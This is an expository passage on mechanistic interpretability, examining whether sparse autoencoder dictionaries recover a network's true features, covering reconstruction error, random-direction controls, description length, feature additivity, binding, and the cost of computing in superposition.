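A list of features could still be a good explanation if the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce were only random noise. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to predict that error from the original activations. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear regression predicted the error vector with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary, where 1 is perfect prediction. The size of the error was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

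The error therefore has structure, but it needn't consist of missing features. In the pentagon example, the encoder gave 0.69 for a feature with value 1, and an error like that is predictable even though the feature is on the list. Engels and colleagues propose that activations also contain a dense component that no sum of a few directions can capture.

A longer list might not remove the error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of $F$ entries as

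$$0.186 + 2.708\, F^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 entries, 22 per cent for a million and 19 per cent for a billion. The limit of 18.6 per cent is an extrapolation, and a different method might do better. If the limit is real, part of what the layer represents is missing from any list this method can produce.

The amount of unexplained variance also doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour is missing. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split the activations for a concept into two components, one with only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Replacing this small component with that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the other component was replaced. The experiment used a proprietary model, and nobody appears to have replicated it.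 Still, it shows why explaining 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet isn't the same as explaining 65 per cent of what the layer does.

### A control with random directions

Nobody has the correct list of features for a real network, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dictionary can pass these tests without learning the right directions.

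They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct number of entries and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all the dictionaries explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of the four types found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent.

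This is a hard test. The compressed-sensing formula $k \log(n/k)$ gives roughly 100 for these numbers, so the width is barely enough even for a decoder that already knows the directions. TopK still recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. In the same setting, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features but explained about 67 per cent of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features.

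Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with controls. In one control, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In others, either the decoder directions or the encoder directions stayed fixed at random values. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries:

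| Dictionary | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one entry | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test. Another test measures how well a language model can use an entry's written description to predict whether the entry is active. The dictionary with nearly frozen directions scored 0.88, and the trained one scored 0.90.

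Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that the controls match trained dictionaries. Their summary uses whichever control did best on each test, and no single control comes close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts.

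The "nearly frozen" decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, but a turn of that size can raise it to 0.6. The encoder in this control is also free to learn, so it can read a feature properly even if the decoder writes it along a distorted direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.3 with the feature, lowered the variance explained to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

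Even so, the controls undermine the common inference that a dictionary's directions are the network's features if its entries get good descriptions and let a classifier recognise concepts. If entries along random directions often do the same, then showing that a network has been decomposed correctly requires stronger evidence. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

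Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the method itself. The controls don't show that networks lack features, or that trained dictionaries learn nothing about them. Some other tests do separate trained dictionaries from controls. In an experiment Shi and colleagues describe, dictionaries for a transformer trained on chess games let researchers reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from an untrained transformer. Dictionaries with frozen random directions were also markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. These tests work because the researchers knew what the network had to represent, which is seldom true of a language model reading ordinary text.

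### Choosing the length with bits

Templeton and colleagues chose the size of their largest training run by estimating which combination of dictionary size and training time would give the lowest loss with the computing power available. This is a sensible way to allocate computing power, but the loss can favour splitting and absorption, so researchers can't use it to judge when the list is long enough. Other measures conflict with each other. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction and the quality of descriptions for every type of dictionary, but made absorption worse for all except Matryoshka, a type that trains shorter lists nested inside longer ones.

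Description length offers a single scale for comparing lists. Imagine sending someone a record of the activations on $N$ tokens. You first send the dictionary, then the active entries for each token, and finally whatever corrections the reconstruction needs. If all $F$ entries are equally common, about $k$ are active on each token, and each value takes $s$ bits, the total is roughly

$$F \times (\text{bits per entry}) + N k (\log_2 F + s) + (\text{bits for corrections})$$

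A longer list may need fewer active entries or fewer corrections, but each active entry takes more bits to name.

Identifying an entry takes 20 bits in a dictionary of the smallest size that Templeton and colleagues used, and 25 bits in one of the largest. If each value takes another 8 bits and the smaller dictionary needs 100 active entries per token, it uses 2,800 bits per token. The larger dictionary uses 33 bits per active entry, so with equally good reconstructions it saves bits on each token only if it needs 84 active entries or fewer. If it needs 70, it saves 490 bits per token. However, its extra 32.5 million entries also have to be sent. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, at 8 bits per number, they take about 600 billion bits, so the larger dictionary reduces the total number of bits only after about 1.2 billion tokens.

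The best length for the list therefore depends on how much text the description has to cover. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the list itself, which can hide a large difference between lists. In the earlier example of six attributes with ten values each, a list of 60 features needs six active entries per object, and a list of all million objects needs one. If all objects are equally common and the code uses the fact that each has one value per attribute, both lists take $6 \log_2 10 = \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits per object. The list of 60 features, which a person could learn, gives a shorter description only when the bits for the list itself are counted.

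Counting bits doesn't automatically prevent absorption either. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs contain an animal and 2 per cent contain a bird. Coding "animal" and "bird" separately takes 0.610 bits per input, while coding "other animal" and "bird" takes 0.544, so the list with absorption gives a shorter code. Coding "animal" for every input and "bird" only when an animal is present takes 0.541, so the faithful list gives the shortest code, but only when the code allows for the hierarchy between the features.

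### Whether a network has one true number of features

Artificial data has a definite number of features because someone put them there, but for a trained network, the evidence so far doesn't point to a single number. Dictionaries of different sizes divide the same concepts differently, and rarer concepts keep appearing as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total for Claude 3 Sonnet, and doubted whether looking for "all the features" was the right way to frame the problem.

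The number of features on the list also depends on what the list has to reproduce. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations assigned 593 entries to one direction with very high variance. Changing that direction at positions after the first in the text had no effect on the model's output. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output assigned two entries to that direction.

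A true number of features may still exist, since the disagreement could come from faults in sparse autoencoders. A better method might produce the same list every time. But if the network's features become gradually rarer and less important, with no clear gap where the list should end, even a perfect method would need a cutoff. The count would then be the number of features needed to reproduce the layer's activations, or its effects, to a stated accuracy on a stated kind of text.

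Olah's argument requires a list of features that is short enough at some useful level of detail, and whose entries mean the same thing whatever else is active. It doesn't require a single true number of features. Absorption shows that sparse training can produce a list whose entries change meaning depending on what else is active, even when the features behind the data don't.

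## Testing whether the features are independent

Olah's argument depends on each feature meaning the same thing whatever else is active, and a dictionary entry with a clear description can still fail this condition. Researchers can test for it by changing one feature to see whether the others stay the same, changing several at once to see whether the effects add up, or removing the same feature in many different sentences. These tests mostly measure a feature's effect on the network's output, which can differ from what the feature represents. In the parity example, every attribute had a clear meaning but no separate effect, so a feature that fails such a test may still belong on the list.

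### Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone

Researchers usually find features by observation. They rank dictionary entries by how closely the entries' activity follows some behaviour in ordinary text, then use the top-ranked entries to steer or edit the model (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, 2026). The ranking can mislead them because ordinary text moves the activations only in certain directions. Two networks could respond identically to all ordinary text but differently when someone moves the activations in a new direction. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top level require an intervention.

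A clean intervention changes the chosen feature and nothing else. Let $h$ be the activation vector, $z$ the values of the dictionary entries, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are their directions. Changing the values to $z'$ then gives

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains why the edit should start from $h$. Replacing $h$ with the dictionary's edited reconstruction would also delete everything the dictionary fails to reproduce, which for Claude 3 Sonnet was up to 35 per cent of the variance. Nobody could then separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the edit. Even an edit that avoids this loss can create activations that the network never produces on its own.

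In toy models, where the true features are known, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how narrow an edit is by dividing the drop in the target feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. For example, when only feature 1 of the five features in a plane is active, at value 1, removing it lowers its own output by 1 and each neighbour's by 0.31. The other two outputs don't change, because the ReLU had already set them to 0. The average change in the four other outputs is 0.155, so the ratio is about 6.5. A ratio near 1 would mean that the edit changed the other features about as much as its target.

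Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers change some features and check the model's answers. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use a benchmark called RAVEL. In RAVEL, researchers take a prompt asking which country Paris is in and replace the features that carry the country with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. If the model stores the country separately from other facts about the city, it should answer "Japan" but still give the right language and continent for Paris.

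This test is demanding because a model that worked out the continent from the country would fail it, even if it had a clear feature for each. Passing it is also limited evidence, since Korznikov and colleagues could edit single facts about as well with nearly random directions as with trained ones.

### Adding up the effects of sixteen features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of removing features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active dictionary features and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They tried 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets per prompt, fitted a model to 256 of them and tested its predictions on the other 128. Their simplest model has only 17 parameters: a constant and one effect per feature.

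They ran this on three language models and six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or recalling a fact. For the median prompt in each of the 18 combinations, the additive prediction missed between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent of the variation in the model's behaviour. Seventeen numbers therefore predicted most of the variation across 65,536 subsets, which is the kind of reduction that Olah's argument depends on. Adding an effect for each of the 120 pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.978 to 0.996.

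However, a small unexplained share can hide a large interaction. In the earlier example of a neuron that receives colour and shape, redness and squareness together had an extra effect of 2.0.

| | Neither | Red | Square | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual input | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Best additive prediction | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The additive prediction is off by 0.5 in every case. It leaves only 13 per cent of the variance unexplained, even though the interaction is larger than either separate effect. In this prediction, squareness raises the input by 0.5, but squareness alone lowers it by 0.5. A good additive fit therefore gives a feature's average effect over many combinations, but the effect in a particular combination can have the opposite sign.

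Effects could also be additive without the dictionary having found the right features, because any set of directions would give additive effects if the rest of the network responded exactly linearly to these changes. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that filled the same subspace and had the same total. The additive prediction was then off by between 2.4 and 17.8 per cent. The dictionary's own directions did better in all 18 combinations, sometimes by a lot (2.2 against 12.0 per cent for verb agreement in Mistral-7B) and sometimes by almost nothing (6.5 against 6.6 per cent for comparing numbers in the same model). Much of the additivity seems to come from the network responding almost linearly to changes of this size, with the dictionary improving on this to a varying degree. Consistent with this, removing only half of each contribution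 made the response more additive in eight of the nine combinations tested.

The effects tend to be less additive when more computation remains. At the earliest layers tested in the three models, the additive prediction missed 11 to 28 per cent on copying, recalling facts and working out which person a sentence refers to. The share missed was lower at the late layers in eight of nine comparisons. This fits the idea that features can combine simply within a layer and still interact in later ones.

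Steering gave a much worse result. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions meant to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to exam questions. The best additive prediction failed to explain 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. The 64 per cent figure isn't comparable with the others, because each direction acted at a different layer, so the later ones changed activations that the earlier ones had already altered. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a small change either flips an answer or has no effect. Even so, anyone who chose a combination of these directions based on their separate effects would often choose badly.

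Across six dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction quality had almost no relation to how well the additive model picked the best subset of features.

### The same feature in different sentences

The additive effects above were fitted separately for each prompt, so they don't show whether a feature does the same thing in another sentence. Hoang and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-2B by removing a single feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed in each. If the feature always did the same thing, the changes would all point in roughly the same direction.

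The researchers expected the answer to depend on the feature's role. Some features seem to carry a fixed piece of information, such as a country. Others seem to support an operation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. They call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like, after the programming distinction between a stored value and a reference to where a value is stored.

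| Features tested | Number | With one stable direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| From copying, rule-following and translation tasks, three dictionaries | 239 | 3 |
| From country facts, ReLU dictionary | 7,715 | 5 |
| From country facts, TopK dictionary | 1,167 | 14 |
| From country facts, Matryoshka dictionary | 1,750 | 6 |

This is less of a problem for the copying features than it seems. A feature that helps to copy a word must raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so the direction of its effect must change even if its function stays the same. The features clearly mattered. With one dictionary, removing nine of them cut accuracy on a labelling task from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 94 per cent on average.

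Only 14 to 36 per cent of the country features, depending on the dictionary, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. This result is harder to explain, because removing "France" should have a similar effect in most sentences about France. The way the features were selected may be partly responsible. In the ReLU dictionary, the selection included 12,900 entries, about a fifth of the total, and many of those may have had little to do with countries. The experiment also covers just one layer of one small model.

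These results show that an entry in the list usually can't describe the feature's effect on the output in a single line. The feature may still mean the same thing throughout, since later layers can use the same information differently in different sentences.

### Features that fill a plane or a curve

Some features may not be directions at all. Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year likewise. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane:

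| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Vertical | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Neither coordinate can be interpreted on its own. A horizontal value of 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Sunday, and only the vertical value distinguishes them. If every feature had to be a single direction with its own meaning, this plane would contradict Olah's premise.

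A researcher could instead list seven directions, one per day. Each would have a clear meaning, but the list would leave out the order of the days. Explaining how a network works out which day comes three days after Friday would then require a table of 49 cases, one for each combination of a starting day and a number of days from zero to six. For months, the table would have 144 cases. On a circle, a single rule covers every case, because moving forward three days always means turning three sevenths of a full circle.

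One reply is to treat the plane as a single entry, "day of the week", with two coordinates that a reader learns together. The entry's meaning doesn't depend on other features, so the list still grows by one entry for each new thing the network represents. This is the same concession as letting features form small groups.

Curves that represent a quantity cause more trouble for methods that look for single directions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described such a curve in a study of how a language model tracks the length of a line of text. According to work by Bhalla and colleagues, cited by Hoang and colleagues, a feature dictionary can cover a curve either with a group of entries that together span the region containing it, or with separate entries that each cover a short stretch of it.

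The circle shows how tiling lengthens the list. Suppose only one entry can be active at a time, and $N$ entries have evenly spaced directions. The worst-placed point lies halfway between two of them, at an angle of $180°/N$, and the best the dictionary can do is to get within

$$\text{error} = \sin(180°/N)$$

of it, for a circle of radius 1. Keeping the error below 10 per cent takes 32 entries, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes 315. If two entries may be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart reproduce every point exactly. The length of the list then reflects the demand for sparsity and accuracy and has nothing to do with how many things the network represents.

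Someone who reads the 32 entries one by one would see "about 30 characters", "about 35 characters" and so on, with no sign that they belong together. Their directions give a clue, because neighbouring tiles on the circle are only 11 degrees apart. A researcher who notices this can replace the 32 entries with one quantity and a description of its curve.

This repair works best when the unit has few dimensions. If a unit mixed two such quantities inseparably, tiling it would take roughly 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, and a unit that mixed four would take about a million. Treating the four-quantity unit as a single entry would shorten the list, but the entry would be useful only if someone could describe how the unit behaves across all four quantities. Otherwise, understanding that one entry would still require working through an exponential number of cases.

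### Which colour goes with which shape

The binding problem, which already affected the compositional code, also threatens the premise. If a layer adds up its active features, a picture of a red square and a blue circle produces the same activations as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A reader could fully understand all four features and still not know which picture the network was given. Elhage and colleagues say that their work doesn't address this problem and treats such a scene only as features that occur together.

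Networks that can tell the two pictures apart must store the pairing somehow. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways to do this, which affect the length of the list differently.

The simplest is to give each object its own slot. The network adds the features of one object as they are and passes those of the other through a fixed matrix $A$ first:

$$r = (\text{red} + \text{square}) + A(\text{blue} + \text{circle})$$

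Exchanging the colours now gives a different vector. If $A$ turns every feature direction into one nearly perpendicular to the others, the network can still recover each feature from each slot. A feature dictionary would probably contain two entries for every feature, "red" and "$A$ red", which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. With $m$ features and $k$ slots, the dictionary has $km$ entries, which is still linear in the number of features. A researcher who worked out what $A$ does could shorten it to $m$ entries and a rule.

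Applying two matrices repeatedly would let a network store a tree, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. The number of positions can double at each level of the tree, so the fifth level below the root could have 32 echoes of every feature. A list of all the echoes would grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, but the explanation would still consist of $m$ features and two matrices.

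Echoes could also make a feature's effect seem inconsistent. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that stores whether the current word is toxic in one direction and whether the previous word was toxic in another. Both directions would help predict toxic text, but the current word might matter more for what comes next. A researcher who found only the direction for the previous word could predict the behaviour well but still fail to change it.

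Binding features by multiplication makes the list of features grow faster. The layer multiplies every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's vector, then compresses the result to fit the space available. Each pair, such as "red square", then has its own direction. With $m$ features there can be $m^2$ pairs, so a thousand features could produce a million entries, and binding three things together could produce a billion. For the four colours and four shapes, the list would again have sixteen entries, as in the local code.

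Some dictionary entries look like products of this kind. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a small language model whose dictionary had no general entry for prepositions but had separate entries for prepositions in scientific contexts and in discussions of poetry. If researchers could factor such entries automatically, the list might shrink again to "preposition", "science", "poetry" and a rule for multiplying. But feature splitting also produces such entries when the network contains no product. Direct evidence for products is mixed, with largely negative results for the vision model CLIP and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

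Transformers have another option, because each word has its own vector. The vectors for "red" and "square" could carry the same arbitrary tag, and those for "blue" and "circle" a different one. Some studies suggest that language models use tags like these. A tag's only meaning is that it matches another tag, so the premise that each part makes sense alone fails for tags. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that tags might be effectively random from one text to the next, in which case dictionary learning would find nothing to list. Yet the mechanism can be explained in one sentence: words with matching tags belong together.

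| Way of storing the pairing | Entries in a plain list of $m$ features | A shorter description |
|---|---|---|
| No pairing stored | $m$ | None needed, but the pictures look the same |
| $k$ slots | $km$ | $m$ features and the matrices for the slots |
| Products of two features | Up to $m^2$ | $m$ features and a rule for multiplying |
| Matching tags | $m$, with the tags left out | $m$ features and a rule for matching |

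The number of features can therefore stay linear even with binding, but only if researchers find the rule as well as the list of directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and it is still unknown how far trained networks rely on each mechanism.

### Animals or attributes

Features can look dependent just because the researcher has named them badly. A comment by Neel Nanda, published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues, gives an example. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read from the transformer's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but a linear probe couldn't, which seemed to count against linear representation. Olah suggested the model might be using other features. Nanda then found that it represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's",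 since it predicted moves for both players. Linear probes could read these features, and when he edited them, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

If a researcher labels the directions "mine" and "my opponent's", each direction keeps the same meaning throughout the game, whereas the labels "black" and "white" would have to be swapped every turn.

In other cases no single vocabulary may be best. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is then one particular combination of the 50 attributes, but it also has its own direction, which later parts of the network can read. A researcher can describe this part of the layer completely with either list. What differs is how many connections she has to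 draw to the rest of the network:

| List | To a circuit that reads one animal | To a circuit that reads one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | Up to 50 | 1 |

A circuit that stores the fact that elephants live in herds is easier to describe in terms of animals than attributes. A circuit that uses size, perhaps one also used for houses, is easier to describe in terms of attributes. On these figures, the list of animals gives fewer connections overall only if more than about 20 circuits use an animal for every one that uses an attribute. We can't determine that ratio from the layer's activations alone.

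We can't simply use the animal and attribute lists together, because each already adds up to the whole activation vector. A sum over all 1,050 features would be twice as large as it should be. Halving every value would fix the total, but a circuit that reads "elephant" would then appear to take half its input from the elephant feature and half from the 50 attributes.

The layer couldn't distinguish an elephant from another animal with exactly the same attributes, so one could object that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is only shorthand. But the herd circuit would be no easier to read in terms of attributes, because its condition would still have 50 parts. The example also works if each animal has some components of its own that aren't attributes.

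The thought experiment is consistent with a linear number of features, because even 1,050 features are very few compared with the number of states. But it undermines an assumption built into sparse autoencoders, that the features the network uses must add up to its activations exactly once. If circuits in the same layer use different sets of features, researchers will have to examine which features the later weights use before they can decide which ones to list.

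### Whether everything has to be a feature

According to the strong feature hypothesis, every property a network represents has its own direction and a meaning that people can understand without reference to other features, so a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. Critics of this hypothesis generally accept that networks have many interpretable features, but doubt that these features account for everything a network knows or does.

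One of their arguments concerns variables that make sense only inside a procedure. A program that goes through a list often keeps a counter of how many steps it has taken. A network might have a direction for such a counter, but no property of the input would correspond to it, so a researcher who looked at the texts that activated it most might see no pattern. The direction would be a unit of the computation, but she could explain it only after understanding the procedure that uses it.

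Another argument is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it has searched through thousands of positions and the first move led to better ones on average. The program may store the pieces, the positions and the final choice, but it need not have a variable for the reason behind the choice. Even if a language model contains nothing like this search, it could still spread its knowledge of a rule, such as how a knight moves, over many small circuits without having a feature for the rule.

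If that happens, some gaps in a dictionary will never be filled. An example might be the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name but that had no entry in its largest dictionary. The strong hypothesis implies that a large enough dictionary would include these boroughs, while on the critics' view some of them may have no corresponding feature to find.

Researchers have often found readable directions and used them to change a model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues also argue that directions are the natural format for storing information because linear operations make up most of a network's computation, and they suspect that other formats are generally inefficient. These are good reasons to expect many features, but they don't show that everything a network represents has a direction, because nobody has shown that directions account for everything in a large network.

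The evidence better fits a weaker hypothesis, that networks represent many of the things they compute with as features, alone or in small groups. Most of Olah's argument still holds under this hypothesis, including the linear count for the part of a layer that does divide into such units. But researchers can't conclude that someone who knows the list of features understands the whole layer, or that the network lacks a piece of knowledge because it isn't on the list.

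As in the parity example, we would also need the list to explain much of what it leaves out, since an account of the chess program's search has to mention pieces, squares and positions.

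## Following the features through the network's weights

A list of features describes what each layer represents. To reverse engineer the network, a person also has to work out how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's. There can be far more connections between the features in two layers than there are features, so the explanation stays short only if most of those connections can be ignored.

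### From weights to connections

Olah imagined reading each weight on its own as a link between two features. This is exact only if every feature has its own neuron. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent "wheel" by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "cat face" by (0.8, −0.6), and a car detector in the next layer might have weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Both neurons respond to both features, so neither weight can be interpreted alone. But the weights can be interpreted together, because a wheel adds 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 to the detector's input and a cat face adds 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

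In general, let $d_i$ be the direction that represents feature $i$ in one layer, $e_j$ the direction that reads feature $j$ in the next, and $W$ the matrix of weights between them. The strength of the connection from $i$ to $j$ is then

$$c_{ji} = e_j \cdot W d_i$$

With a million features in each layer, there are $10^{12}$ of these numbers, and reading them at one a minute would take more than eight million years of full-time work. Two layers of 4,096 neurons have only 16.8 million weights between them, so the table of connections has about 60,000 times as many entries as the weight matrix it comes from.

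Most of the table is probably not worth reading. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so almost every pair of features has a small connection that is only interference. If each feature had 20 connections that mattered, a list of those connections would have 20 million entries and would still grow linearly with the number of features. But a researcher can't discard every weak connection, because a hundred weak ones acting together can have as much effect as one strong one.

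A neuron's nonlinear function also makes the effect of each connection depend on the others, as with the earlier ReLU neuron that responded only to a red square. A reader can understand that neuron by remembering two weights and a threshold. If hundreds of unrelated features feed the same neuron, she also has to know which of them can be active together.

### Absolute values on shared neurons

The toy models of superposition described earlier stored features and read them back without computing anything new. A further experiment from the same work required a network to output the absolute value of every feature. The features had values between −1 and 1 and were usually zero. Two ReLU neurons are enough for one feature, because

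$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this arrangement.

A larger version had 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were often active, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were sparse enough, some neurons responded to several, and the network handled more features than it had neurons. The neurons for the most important features still tended to respond to just one. Many others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more.

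A single weight can be misleading. In one trained network, for example, a neuron receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −1/2. It passes its output to the result for A with a weight of 1/2 and to the result for B with a weight of 2.

| Active feature | Neuron's output | Added to the result for A | Added to the result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B at −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

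Each feature contributes the right value to its own result, but A also adds 4 to the result for B, which should be 0. The network therefore has another neuron that responds to A and lowers the result for B. If this neuron subtracts 4 or more, the final ReLU outputs 0. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would conclude that A strongly raises the result for B, but the two paths together do not raise it.

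The description in terms of features, that the network outputs |A| and |B|, is much simpler but only approximately true. Suppose the second neuron lowers the result for B by 4, and a separate neuron handles positive values of B. If A and B are both 1, the first neuron outputs 1.5 and adds 3 to the result for B, the second subtracts 4, and the separate neuron adds 1. The result for B is then 0 instead of 1. Sparsity makes this error tolerable, but the simpler description still fails on some inputs.

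### Why computing needs more neurons than storing

A layer can store a number of features that is exponential in its width if few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for some families of tasks, computing that many features is harder than storing them. In one family, the network receives on/off features and must output new ones, each active when two particular inputs, such as "red" and "square", are both active. In another, it must rearrange the features into a given order.

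The proof counts how many different tasks the same architecture must be able to carry out. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, and the network needs different parameters for each. The parameters must therefore contain at least

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!) \approx 18.5 \text{ million bits}$$

At 8 bits each, this takes 2.3 million parameters. If they form one square matrix, it must connect about 1,500 neurons to 1,500 others. By comparison, 39 on/off neurons have enough patterns to record which two of a million features are active.

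In general, computing $m'$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, whereas storing them can take as few as $\log m'$. A layer of $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, even if it makes mistakes on some inputs. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this limit, using about $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons. Their construction works best when very few features are active, because its size includes a factor of $v\,2^v$ for $v$ active features. For 20 active features, that factor is about 21 million.

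These results assume a fixed number of bits per parameter and an architecture that can do every task in the family. A network built for one task might need far less. Still, the ability to share neurons is common. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer that computes many more pairwise combinations than it has neurons, and proves that randomly initialised networks are very likely to emulate it.

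The limit makes very long feature lists less likely. By the earlier estimate, 8,192 dimensions have room for 780 million directions with small overlaps. If the constant is 1, a layer of that width could compute only about five million features of the kinds that Adler and Shavit study.

The pairwise task also has a short explanation. The task defines each new feature by just two old ones, and naming two old features out of a million takes 40 bits. A million new features therefore take 40 million bits, so the description grows almost linearly with the number of features. The task doesn't show whether features in trained networks depend on so few others.

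### Proving that a mechanism works

A good explanation of a network should let us establish facts about it with less work than trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and compared how much computation each proof took with the accuracy it guaranteed.

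Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks learned a simple method. They attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the numbers they attend to.

One proof runs the network on every input without using this mechanism. A shorter proof separates the network into the part that directs attention, the part that copies, and a direct path from the last number to the output. For the input 10, 23, 50, 31, it checks simpler sequences that contain 50, end in 31, and include at most one of the other two numbers. If the network gives the right answer for all of those, it must also be right for the original input, so the proof has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four.

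Other proofs are even shorter and use the learned mechanism, for instance by replacing the attention scores with a rule that depends only on the size of each number.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Shorter proof, with careful handling of errors | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
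| Same approach without one of its refinements | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The unexplained numbers are the ones a person would still have to measure after accepting the explanation. The proof that checks every input leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of $2^{24}$ inputs. Using the network's structure cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The networks are right about 99.9 per cent of the time in every case, so the lower figures reflect how much the explanation can guarantee.

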